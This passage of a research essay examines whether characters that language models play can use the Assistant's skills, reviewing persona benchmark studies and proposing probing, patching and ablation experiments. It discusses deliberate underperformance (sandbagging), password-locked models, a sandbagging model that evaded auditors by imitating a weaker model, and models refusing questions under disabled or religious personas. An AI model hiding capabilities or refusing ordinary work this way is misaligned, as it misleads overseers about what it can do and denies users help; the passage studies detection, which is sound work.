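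That number means nothing without a baseline, because almost any change to the earlier text will alter some selections. In one of Ternovtsii and Bilak's examples, the word "bank" appeared once after "muddy river" and once after "central". At the first routing step, only one of the seven experts involved ran in both cases. The right comparison for personas is a paraphrase that keeps the character the same, such as "You are a physicist" and "Respond as a physicist". The quantity of interest is the excess,

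$$\Delta^{(l)} = \text{JSD}\big(f^{(l)}_{\text{physicist}}, f^{(l)}_{\text{child}}\big) - \text{JSD}\big(f^{(l)}_{\text{physicist}}, f^{(l)}_{\text{physicist, reworded}}\big),$$

averaged over many equations and many wordings for both characters. If rewording alone gives 0.015, a divergence of 0.017 between personas is negligible. If rewording gives 0.002, the persona has a real effect on routing.

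Averaging expert use over a whole solution can hide differences in routing. If the physicist uses one expert for "16" and another for "8", and the child uses them the other way round, the two distributions match although the routing differs on both tokens. Researchers should therefore also compare the selections token by token. They would also need a second control, a sentence with no mathematics in it, such as "The train leaves at nine". If the excess is just as large for that sentence, it probably reflects the character's manner rather than how the character does algebra.

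With a fixed solution, the model may stop treating the speaker as a child after a few correct steps, because flawless algebra is out of character for a child. The first few tokens are less affected. Researchers could also compare two characters who would both write the correct solution, such as the physicist and a lawyer.

An excess close to zero would be good evidence that the two personas don't have separate experts for algebra. They could still differ in what their attention heads contribute or in what a shared expert computes. A large excess would show that they use different experts, but not that the difference matters for the answer. To test whether it matters, researchers could make the physicist's run use the child's expert selections and see whether the probability of 8 falls, with selections from a reworded physicist prompt as the control. If it falls only with the child's selections,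 the routing affects the algebra. If it stays the same, the experts the child uses can do the physicist's algebra too.

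## Benchmark tests of models told to play someone

The simplest way to test a character's skill is to prompt a model to play the character and then give it a benchmark test. This avoids the damage that steering and pruning can cause. In 2023 tests, some personas lowered scores by a third or more. Later tests of knowledge and arithmetic mostly found smaller drops, but we can't tell from a score alone whether a character that fails has lost access to a skill or only writes as if it had.

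### Early results

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) gave models personas with prompts such as "If you were a 4-year-old" in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. In one experiment, Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model, chose ten times between two slot machines, and the prompt listed its earlier choices and winnings. Personas aged 2 and 4 won less than those aged 13 and 20, while age made no significant difference from 20 to 60. Up to 20, younger personas also chose the machine with the less certain payout more often, as children do in experiments. Confusion alone would not explain that preference.

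The researchers also tested expert personas on MMLU. The model did better when playing an expert in the question's field than when playing an expert in another field. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities for the next token, so the model could not reason in writing before answering.

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects. They gave four models 24 sets of questions, on subjects from mathematics to law, under 19 personas defined by disability, religion, race, gender or politics. The models had to show their work, and each score was an average over nine runs with three wordings. In the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, the physically disabled persona and the religious persona each scored at least 35% lower on average than a persona described only as a human. These are relative losses, so a 35% loss would lower a score of 60%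 to 39%. The religious persona lost 69% on college chemistry but only 11% on high school world history.

When the researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5 directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, it answered no. Yet when it played a disabled person, 58% of its errors were refusals to answer. The rest were wrong answers, often with no mention of the disability.

GPT-4-Turbo seemed less affected. In that model, 42% of personas did significantly worse on at least one set of questions, compared with 80% in the June version of ChatGPT-3.5. But a persona with no real effect would show at least one significant loss nearly half the time in 24 independent tests at the usual 5% level, unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The size of the losses in ChatGPT-3.5 is much better evidence than these counts.

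Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions and found that adding a persona did not improve accuracy over using none. Picking the best persona for each question in hindsight did raise accuracy, but methods for predicting the best one often did no better than random choice. If particular personas owned particular knowledge, it should have been easier to predict which would answer correctly. The gain from picking in hindsight could simply come from having many attempts at each question.

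Average scores can also hide many changes in individual answers. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, had a model choose a suitable persona for each question, such as a civil engineer for a problem about construction. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, adding the persona changed 15.75% of answers from wrong to right and 13.78% from right to wrong. The score rose by only about two points, although nearly 30% of answers were affected. Some of these changes might also occur if the same prompt were run twice.

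Personas lowered Llama 3 8B's scores on seven of 12 sets of questions. But a persona raised one of GPT-4's scores from 19.8% to 92.8%. The task was to join the last letters of several words, so that "Ada Lovelace" gives "ae". GPT-4 almost certainly had this skill already, since the much smaller Llama scored 86% without a persona. The persona probably led GPT-4 to work through the letters or to give its answer in the expected form. A model's score without a persona can therefore understate its competence.

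### Three readings of a lower score

A persona may score lower because the network is portraying a less able character. The network could give the right answer but instead writes what it predicts the character would write, and that prediction may come from a stereotype. Alternatively, the network may never carry out the necessary reasoning while in character, so the right answer doesn't arise anywhere in the run. Or the extra text in the prompt may interfere with the network's processing, in which case an equally long sentence about the weather might lower the score just as much.

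If the model worked out the answer but withheld it, that would mean the persona blocks only the expression of the answer. If the reasoning never ran, that would suggest either that the persona blocks the computation or that the machinery for it is missing. If the instruction to play someone merely disturbed the model, we would learn little about personas.

Marks and colleagues imagine a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. If a persona picks 50°C over 100°C on a multiple-choice question, the network may have retrieved 100°C and rejected it as out of character, it may never have retrieved 100°C, or an irrelevant sentence in the prompt may have changed the answer. The grader records the same wrong answer in each case, so the output alone can't show which explanation is right.

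Asking the Assistant the same question can rule out ignorance as the reason for the persona's answer. Marks and colleagues suspect that ignorance is why assistants miscount the letter r in "strawberry". But if the Assistant answers 100°C, all three explanations for the persona's answer remain possible. Scores from many personas can make some of them less likely, but researchers need further controls to separate them.

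### Names, colours and experts

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some prompts gave the model a detail that should make no difference, such as the name Gustavo or a favourite colour. In the worst case, these details lowered a model's score by almost 30 percentage points. Depending on the model and the type of detail, they significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse.

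People who like red aren't worse at algebra, so playing the persona faithfully is a poor explanation for these losses. The researchers' measure exaggerates the typical effect because it takes the worst result from 12 names or six colours, but they also found significant losses on average across all tasks. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

A persona's education level had little effect on scores. The personas ranged from uneducated to graduate level, and each step up added an average of 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points over all five steps. Real people with such different schooling would differ far more on university-level questions and competition mathematics. A short description of a poorly educated character therefore does little to stop a network from using its capabilities. A loss of two or three points for a ten-year-old persona would also be hard to interpret, since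 a name or a favourite colour can lower the score as much.

Expert personas improved scores or made no significant difference on at least 78% of tasks for every model. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports more consistent losses on MMLU, where accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a brief expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In an example from another test, Mistral-7B without a persona correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. When it played a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, although there is only one.

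An expert should not know less than the Assistant, so faithful portrayal doesn't explain these losses either. Longer descriptions caused larger losses. This is consistent with the added text disturbing recall, but it might also have drawn the model further into the role.

In two models trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, Hu and colleagues found that all 12 personas, including a critic and a safety monitor, improved scores for reasoning, coding and science. Personas that matched the subject had little or no advantage over random ones. These results are the clearest sign that the prompt text itself matters, and Hu and colleagues suggest that any long, structured prompt leads such models to reason more. If so, the gain is almost no evidence about a particular character's access to knowledge.

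The 2023 losses in ChatGPT-3.5 had a different cause. The instructions for Gupta and colleagues' human persona differed from the others only in the description of the person, and that persona scored about the same as no persona. The extra text alone therefore did not measurably lower scores. The losses depended on whom the text described, so the likelier explanations are that the model portrayed a stereotype or that the stereotype kept it from attempting the problem.

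### Results on newer models

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and made a second version of each request without the role. Both versions had the same strict constraints, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences. A program checked whether the responses met the constraints, and another language model judged their content for signs of expert reasoning. The table shows, in percentage points, how the role changed the results for six of the eight models.

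| Model | Following constraints | Depth of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.5 | +19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 |

The gains in depth show how a role can bring out knowledge that the model doesn't use by default. One request asked for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model gave a generic method. With the words "as a data scientist", its answer dealt with the shortage of septic patients in the data and included a warning that large amounts of fluid can be dangerous after a brain injury. The network can't have learned any of this from four extra words, so the same weights could already produce the better answer, and the role made it more likely.

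The loss in following constraints is harder to explain. A cardiologist can write without commas, so a model that fails to do so in that role isn't accurately portraying someone less able. The losses were largest for constraints on the body of the text and smaller for those on its outer form, and longer replies didn't explain them. Perhaps the style of a professional document competes with the constraint. But Ji and colleagues didn't test roles unrelated to the task, so the extra words in the prompt may themselves cause some of the loss.

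Prompted roles also affect this skill differently from steering, so a persona's effect on a benchmark evidently depends on how researchers produce the persona. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that changing personality neurons raised scores on IFEval, the benchmark from which Ji and colleagues took their constraints.

The effects of personas on tests of knowledge and mathematics have probably shrunk since 2023. The later studies mostly report changes of a few points for expert or education labels, while Gupta and colleagues found average losses of more than a third. Ji and colleagues also cite a 2025 report in the *Prompting Science* series, in which Basil, Shapiro and colleagues conclude that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. However, these studies used different personas and questions, and none repeats the 2023 tests of disability and religious personas on a 2026 model. Newer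 models may simply have stopped refusing questions because of a persona's disability or religion, which would remove many of the errors without changing how the network reasons.

Even the least affected model still lost 17 points on following constraints. In the Qwen3.5 family, the loss grew slightly with size, from 24.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 28.9 at 397 billion. Greater capability alone therefore doesn't seem to protect a model from every effect of playing a role.

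### What written-out reasoning adds

If a persona's written reasoning reaches the correct answer of 100°C but its final answer is 50°C, the network had the fact. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a withheld answer without access to the network's activations. It is less helpful when it contains a mistake, because the model may have made the mistake on purpose.

*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models told to play a middle school student who was either strong or weak in mathematics. One-sentence descriptions had produced identical outputs for the two students, so the researchers listed the weak student's difficulties, such as careless errors and counting on fingers, and asked for realistic mistakes. In a further condition, the model reviewed its reply and revised it to fit the student better. The table shows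 accuracy for five of the models on 100 grade-school problems, averaged over three runs.

| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 94.0 | 79.3 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 97.7 | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 97.0 | 79.3 | 74.0 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

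Claude 3.5 Sonnet's revised answers are the best evidence here that a persona can withhold an answer. Playing the weak student, the model got 74% of the problems right at first but only 27% after revision. On at least 47% of the problems, the same character gave the right answer and later replaced it with a wrong one, so the network had evidently solved them. The 26% that the student got wrong at first are less clear, because the model may have calculated the right answer without writing it or made up a mistake without calculating anything.

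One of the study's sample replies shows how hard it can be to tell what caused such a mistake. The problem gives Aliya's age as 3, makes Shawna three times as old as Aliya, and makes Shawna's father five times as old as Shawna. The weak student counts on fingers and gets 8 for Shawna's age, then corrects it to 9. For the father's age, the student adds up nines and gets 44 instead of 45. The network might have computed 45 and then changed it by one. But 44 is also a natural slip when adding five nines, so a network that has learned how children make mistakes could write it without first computing 45.

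The student also follows the researchers' instructions to label some errors in the text, for example as careless. Such a label shows that the network represents the step as a mistake, but not that it has worked out the correct step. The error is therefore more likely to be a deliberate portrayal than a real failure to add.

OpenAI's o1 stayed 99% accurate whether it played a weak or a strong student, although the two students reasoned in clearly different styles. o1 reasons at length before it replies, so it may solve each problem before it starts to write as the student. The prompt also required the final answer as a number on the last line, which may have led o1 to give the true answer there instead of the student's. In either case, adopting the weak student's style didn't prevent the network from using its arithmetic ability.

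A model can also solve a problem in writing and then contradict itself without playing an unusual character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum twice in its written reasoning but began its reply by calling it incorrect, then apologised and corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. A persona that reasons correctly and answers wrongly may therefore be showing a similar tendency rather than deliberately portraying ignorance.

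It can also be unclear whose reasoning the text represents. Marks and colleagues consider whether the network treats the reasoning a model writes before its reply as the Assistant's own thoughts or as a calculation that helps the network simulate the Assistant. The same question arises when a model reasons before replying as a ten-year-old. If the reasoning belongs to the Assistant and only the reply belongs to the child, a correct derivation shows that the network can do the algebra, but not that it can do so while writing as the child.

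### The coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant doesn't write. In one prompt, a user says they will flip a coin to choose the Assistant's task. The Assistant will calculate the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The user's message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it.

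When "heads" led to a dice problem and "tails" led to a poisoning request, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Dice problems are among the tasks the Assistant likes most, and the poisoning request is among those it likes least. The researchers repeated the test with 50 prompts, which paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones, both ways round. The model still favoured the outcome that led to the liked task, so a general preference for the word "heads" can't explain the result. The base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

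Post-training thus seems to have given the model preferences that also affect the words it writes for the user. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, that it may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or that the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the model writes. The last explanation would fit shared machinery well, because training one character would then change components that other characters also use.

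The effect doesn't extend to everything the model writes. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem. But when Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, also without the dialogue format, it always changed the subject.

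Naming one side of a coin takes no skill, so these results are not direct evidence of whether the simulated user could solve an equation with machinery that the network acquired while training as the Assistant. A comparable test of skill would have the model continue the user's turn by solving a kind of problem that it learned to solve only in post-training.

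## Experimental designs for testing a character's full competence

A persona's benchmark score is only a lower bound on its competence. Researchers can investigate a low score in five ways, from adding a few sentences to the prompt to disabling parts of the network. The simpler methods can show that a persona has access to a skill, but researchers need the more invasive methods to test whether it uses the Assistant's components.

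### A reason to do well

Suppose the villain who wants the reader to fail an exam answers 6 when asked to solve 4x − 7 = 2x + 9. Researchers can then give the same character a reason to answer correctly, such as a vault that opens only if he enters the right value of x. If he writes 8, which is correct, the network can solve the equation while writing as the villain. He may still be using components of his own rather than shared ones, because either could produce the right answer.

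If he still writes 6, the result means little, because the new story may not have changed the motive the network gives him. The method also works only for characters who deliberately underperform. A ten-year-old who badly wants a prize still can't do algebra he hasn't learned, so a faithful portrayal of him would still give wrong answers.

The main control is a neutral passage of the same length, such as a description of the vault's paintwork. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) show why this matters in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained some models to underperform deliberately (sandbagging), and another team tried to tell them apart from ordinary models. The second team's prompts included Bible verses and other text that should not have helped. Some unrelated prompts raised the scores of ordinary models at least as much as those of sandbagging models. The Assistant should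 therefore get the vault story too, in case it raises every persona's score.

### Brief fine-tuning and password-locked models

Researchers can also train a copy of the model on a few correct algebra solutions in the villain's voice, then test the villain on geometry and probability. Since a few algebra solutions can't teach geometry, a large gain in geometry would suggest that the network already had the skill and that training made it available to the villain.

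To find out how well this works, one needs models with a hidden ability of known size. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built them by training a model on two kinds of example:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \,\cup\, \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}.$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y_{\text{weak}}$ is an answer from a much weaker model, and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is a good answer. The locked model learns to answer well only if the password comes before and after the problem. In 80% of the weak examples, the researchers added a wrong password, so the model had to recognise the right one. Because the researchers knew the password, they could measure the model's full ability and then how much of it fine-tuning recovered without the password.

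For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a multiple-choice example gives the model only one letter to learn from. A model trained on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics did as well in other areas as one trained on examples from all of them. Training also carried over between mathematics and coding, and between subjects locked with different passwords, although the results on MMLU varied by subject.

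In a variant that comes closer to a persona, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to solve problems well in English but to imitate the weak model in Spanish with plain-text notation. A few correct Spanish solutions restored its performance, although it had seen no good ones during the training that locked it.

The method failed or worked less well in several cases:

- When the task was to explain a bug in a program, training on reference explanations never brought the model up to its performance with the password. Training on explanations from the strong model did, so the demonstrations probably need to be ones the model can easily imitate.
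- Demonstrations from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, made the locked models better than Llama 7B itself. However, they often stayed far below their full ability, however many demonstrations they received.
- Reinforcement learning, which used only a score for each answer, depended on how good the locked model's answers were at the start. In mathematics, a model locked to imitate a very weak one rarely found a correct solution to reinforce.
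- Small models that learned the password rule from the beginning of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked later.

The last result matters for personas because a network learns about villains during pre-training, so a villain's hidden skill may be harder to recover than a password-locked one. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a locked model follows a simple rule, while other hidden abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways.

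Later studies had mixed results. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in both sandbagging models in their final game. On one task, a model gained about 35 points, although its password raised its score by only 13, so the demonstration must have done more than remove the lock. Ordinary models also sometimes gained 10 points. The Assistant therefore needs the same training as the villain, and the villain's gain counts only if it is larger than the Assistant's.

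Some copies should also train on the villain's usual wrong answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on even a few of the weak model's answers slightly improved performance on two of four tasks.

A model may still have a skill that a test fails to recover. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026) fine-tuned two password-locked Mistral models on correct demonstrations and reached only 28% and 18% accuracy. With five solved examples in the prompt, the same models reached 58% and 51%. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026) trained a model that mostly kept withholding answers after brief fine-tuning, and used its written reasoning to check that it still had the skill.

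Even a quick recovery wouldn't show which components the villain uses, because training might either unlock his own circuit or switch him to the Assistant's.

### Reading the answer that the villain doesn't write

To test whether the model still does the algebra when the villain answers wrongly, researchers can train a probe on the Assistant's runs to read the value of x just before the model writes it. They then apply the probe to runs in which the villain writes the wrong number. If there are 20 possible values, guessing would be right 5% of the time. A second probe can look for the 16 in the intermediate step 2x = 16, which the model doesn't write. Finding it would be better evidence that the network carried out that step.

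The probe also has to work when the villain at the vault answers correctly. If it fails there, it may not work on text in his voice, and we can't conclude anything from its failure to find 8 in his wrong answers. As a further control, researchers can train a probe on shuffled answers to see how well it scores without real signal.

Probing for the number is safer than probing for whether the model treats a statement as true. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representation of what is factual flipped back and forth with the role. The paper attributes this to role-play, not to a change in what the model knows. A truth probe might likewise mark the villain's 6 as true even though the network had computed 8.

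Truth probes are still useful for characters with sincere but outdated beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) contrasts claims believed in a character's era with claims that were false in that era. For the ancient astronomer, a probe might classify a claim about epicycles as true but a claim that no astronomer of his time accepted as false. That would suggest that the character's beliefs had changed the signal, rather than that the probe had stopped working.

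### Transplanting a half-finished solution

Researchers can test whether the villain's later layers can use a 16 that the Assistant computed. They have the Assistant solve 4x − 7 = 2x + 9 and the villain at the vault solve 4x − 7 = 2x + 3, both without writing out any steps. The Assistant's activations should contain 16 at some point and the villain's should contain 10, and later layers should halve these to give 8 and 5. The researchers find a layer where a probe can read 16 but not yet 8, then copy the Assistant's activation at that layer into the villain's run.

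If the villain writes 8 after the Assistant's activation is copied into his run, his later layers have halved the Assistant's 16. The result would be trivial if the copied activation already contained 8, so the choice of layer matters.

The reverse transplant tests whether the villain who wants the reader to fail has worked out the answer. Researchers copy the activation from his run on the original equation, where he writes 6, into the Assistant's run on the other equation. If the Assistant then writes 8 instead of 5, the villain's run contained the correct 16.

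Poonia and Jain provide a starting point for this design, including a strict measure of success: whether patching makes the expected answer the model's top choice. But their choice of questions left little room for patching to do harm, so a better test would use all the problems and transplant in both directions. It would also need three controls:

- Transplants between two wordings of the Assistant prompt show how well the method works when the persona stays the same.
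- Transplants from a sentence without mathematics show how much damage copying causes.
- Ratings of the villain's voice show whether the transplant turned him into the Assistant.

If the villain had a separate circuit for algebra, its later layers might be unable to use the representation of 16 transplanted from the Assistant. But two separate circuits could store numbers in the same format, since both add to the same residual stream. A successful transplant is therefore good evidence of a shared format and weaker evidence of a shared circuit.

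### Disabling the Assistant's circuit

The most direct test finds the components that the Assistant needs for algebra and disables them while the villain is at the vault. Researchers use one set of equations to find the circuit and another to test it. They replace each component's output with its average over other equations, then compare how many points each persona loses:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{villain's loss}}{\text{Assistant's loss}}.$$

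If the Assistant's score falls from 90% to 20% and the villain's from 88% to 22%, $\rho$ is 66/70, or 0.94. A value near 1 suggests that both use the circuit, and a value near 0 suggests that the villain uses a different one. The best baseline is the same ratio for a reworded Assistant prompt. Circuit overlap and similar use of experts would also support sharing, but neither shows that the villain depends on the components.

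Disabling random components from the same layers controls for general damage. If the villain stops being menacing or grammatical, the intervention has probably disabled more than algebra. Researchers should also run the reverse test, using a circuit found under the villain. If each circuit matters only to its own persona, each persona most likely owns its circuit. If the villain can still do algebra without the Assistant's circuit, and the Assistant can still do it without the villain's, spare components may be taking over.

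The closest existing experiment disabled components that seem to suppress answers, rather than those that produce them. Niyigaba and colleagues gave four models the same questions, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. Using 400 MMLU questions, they measured how closely the activations of each pair of attention heads varied together and sorted the heads into groups. With the incentive to answer wrongly, heads were less connected to others in their group in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. Rewording the instruction to answer correctly changed this measure less than the incentive did.

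They then set the heads that had lost the most connections to zero at the last token of the prompt. This recovered part of the suppressed accuracy and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. It also worked better, on average, than zeroing random heads, heads in the same layers, or heads with similar numbers of connections.

The models could therefore still answer without those heads, which is consistent with the heads controlling access to shared knowledge. However, an instruction to fail is much simpler than a character. The experiment also didn't identify the components that retrieve the answers, so it can't show whether a villain and the Assistant use the same ones.

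### One villain, one Assistant and the same problems

A full study of the villain could use 1,470 problems. Of these, 600 would be equations, with half used to train probes and find circuits, and the other half used for testing. The other 870 would cover geometry, probability and counting, and the model would never train on them.

The study would compare the Assistant, the exam villain who wants the reader to fail, and the villain at the vault. It would also test the Assistant and the exam villain separately with a neutral passage as long as the vault story. Each persona would have five wordings, each used for 174 of the 870 problems, so that no single wording could determine the result. Matching conditions would use the same wording for the same problem.

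A program would mark the final answers. One person would remove the threats and flourishes from the derivations, and other people would then rate the derivations without knowing which persona had produced them. Expectations can mislead a rater. Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which one model was an ordinary small model padded to look larger. The investigators expected it to be more capable and found many of its failures suspicious.

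The three arrangements predict different results.

| Test of the villain | Algebra shared, answer withheld | Algebra shared but gated off | Algebra owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to do well | Score rises to the Assistant's level | Score rises if the new motive opens the gate | Score rises to whatever his own components can reach |
| Brief fine-tuning | A few examples help in every subject | A few examples help, perhaps only in subjects behind the same gate | Slow gains, mostly in algebra, unless training gives him the Assistant's circuit |
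| Probe during wrong answers | Reads 16 and 8 | Reads neither, but works at the vault | May read neither, even at the vault |
| Transplant of the Assistant's 16 at the vault | He writes 8 | He writes 8 | Little effect, unless both circuits use the same format |
| Assistant's circuit disabled at the vault | Both personas fail | Both personas fail | The Assistant fails and the villain still succeeds |

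Suppose the Assistant scores 90%, the exam villain scores 12% with or without the neutral passage, and the villain at the vault scores 88%. The vault story then restores nearly all of the lost accuracy, and the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. If the probe reads the right number in 80% of the exam villain's wrong answers, the model usually does the algebra even when the villain lies. If the probe reads it in only 5% of those answers but works well at the vault, the model probably never does the algebra as the exam villain. If the villain at the vault still scores 85% with the Assistant's circuit disabled, other components can do the algebra, whatever the probe found.

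### How many problems the study needs

Giving both personas the same problems makes small differences easier to detect. Chen, Wang and colleagues used this kind of pairing to study steering. A standard method for paired results, McNemar's test, uses only the problems whose outcome changes, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If $p$ is the share of problems that change and $d$ is the drop in accuracy, the number needed is approximately

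$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{p} + 0.84\sqrt{p - d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}.$$

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a three-point drop when 10% of problems change, $d$ is 0.03 and $p$ is 0.10:

$$n = \frac{(0.620 + 0.265)^2}{0.0009} \approx 870.$$

About 57 of the 870 answers would change from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. If each persona were given separate problems, detecting a fall from 90% to 87% would require about 1,770 problems per persona.

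| Drop in accuracy | Problems that change outcome | Paired problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 10% | 870 |
| 3 points | 30% | about 2,610 |
| 5 points | 10% | about 310 |
| 20 points | 30% | about 60 |

A pilot should estimate the share of answers that change, because it can be large. Kim and colleagues found that adding a persona changed nearly 30% of answers on one set of algebra problems. The 300 test equations are plenty for testing the effect of disabling a circuit, where the expected loss is large. Running every problem under all five wordings would make each result more reliable, but it would still give 870 independent problems, not 4,350.

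Finding no significant drop doesn't show that two personas are equally good. If the villain at the vault scores two points below the Assistant and 10% of answers change, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from almost zero to about four points, which rules out a large loss but not a small one.

### Multi-step tasks

Multiple-choice questions can miss differences in planning, keeping track of intermediate results and recovering from mistakes. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) gave models irrelevant demographic personas and tested them as agents, which carry out a task over many steps. GPT-4o-mini's performance fell by up to 19% under racial personas, and tasks requiring multi-step reasoning and planning were affected much more than others.

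Long tasks also make small differences easier to detect. Suppose the Assistant completes each step correctly 99% of the time and the villain 98%. Detecting that one-point gap with single questions would require about 2,350 pairs of answers if one character was right and the other wrong in 3% of pairs, the most these scores allow. If one mistake ruins a 30-step task, the Assistant finishes 74% of tasks and the villain 55%, and about 100 tasks would be enough. Real agents can correct some mistakes, so the gap would usually be smaller.

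Leaving out such tasks can hide a gate completely. One of the sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues studied underperformed only on a task that required tools. The investigators ran out of time to train it on that task, and training on other tasks didn't help, so they classified it as an ordinary model.

Agent tasks for the villain should be harmless, such as repairing the timetable program for his private railway. A program can test whether the repair works, so researchers don't have to rely on what he says about it. Researchers need to check the persona throughout the task, because technical work tends to keep models close to the Assistant, as Lu and colleagues found. If the villain has turned into the Assistant by the tenth step, his success shows only what the Assistant can do.

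### Refusal, pretence and inability

A refusal is usually easy to identify because the reply doesn't attempt the problem. Researchers should count refusals separately and check whether the villain also refuses trivial requests, such as adding 2 and 3. Removing refusals may not restore a skill. When Taylor and colleagues trained models not to refuse, refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most other tests got worse.

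Deliberate errors can show up in multiple-choice scores. Random guessing among four options gets about 25% right, so a much lower score suggests that the model knows which answers to avoid. Llama-3.3-70B scored only 6.5% on one set of science questions when Niyigaba and colleagues gave it an incentive to fail. The comparison should include only replies that choose an option, since refusals would also lower the score. With 870 such replies, fewer than about 192 correct answers would be hard to explain by guessing.

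This check would miss a villain who fails more subtly. Taylor and colleagues describe a sandbagging model that had learned to imitate a weaker model's probabilities, and the investigators found nothing suspicious in its replies. The child persona poses the same problem, because a good portrayal of a child includes the same mistakes that someone who really can't do algebra would make.

The Assistant's correct answers show that the network can solve the problems, but the machinery that the villain or child uses may still be unable to. Inability is the more likely explanation when a persona scores no better than chance, a reason to do well doesn't help, and fine-tuning improves only the subject it covers. A probe that finds the correct answer when the same persona solves easier problems should also fail to find it on the problems the persona gets wrong. Because a network can produce all these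 results while withholding a skill, researchers should then try transplanting a half-finished solution from the Assistant into the child. If the child can then finish the problem, its later layers work and the failure comes from an earlier step.
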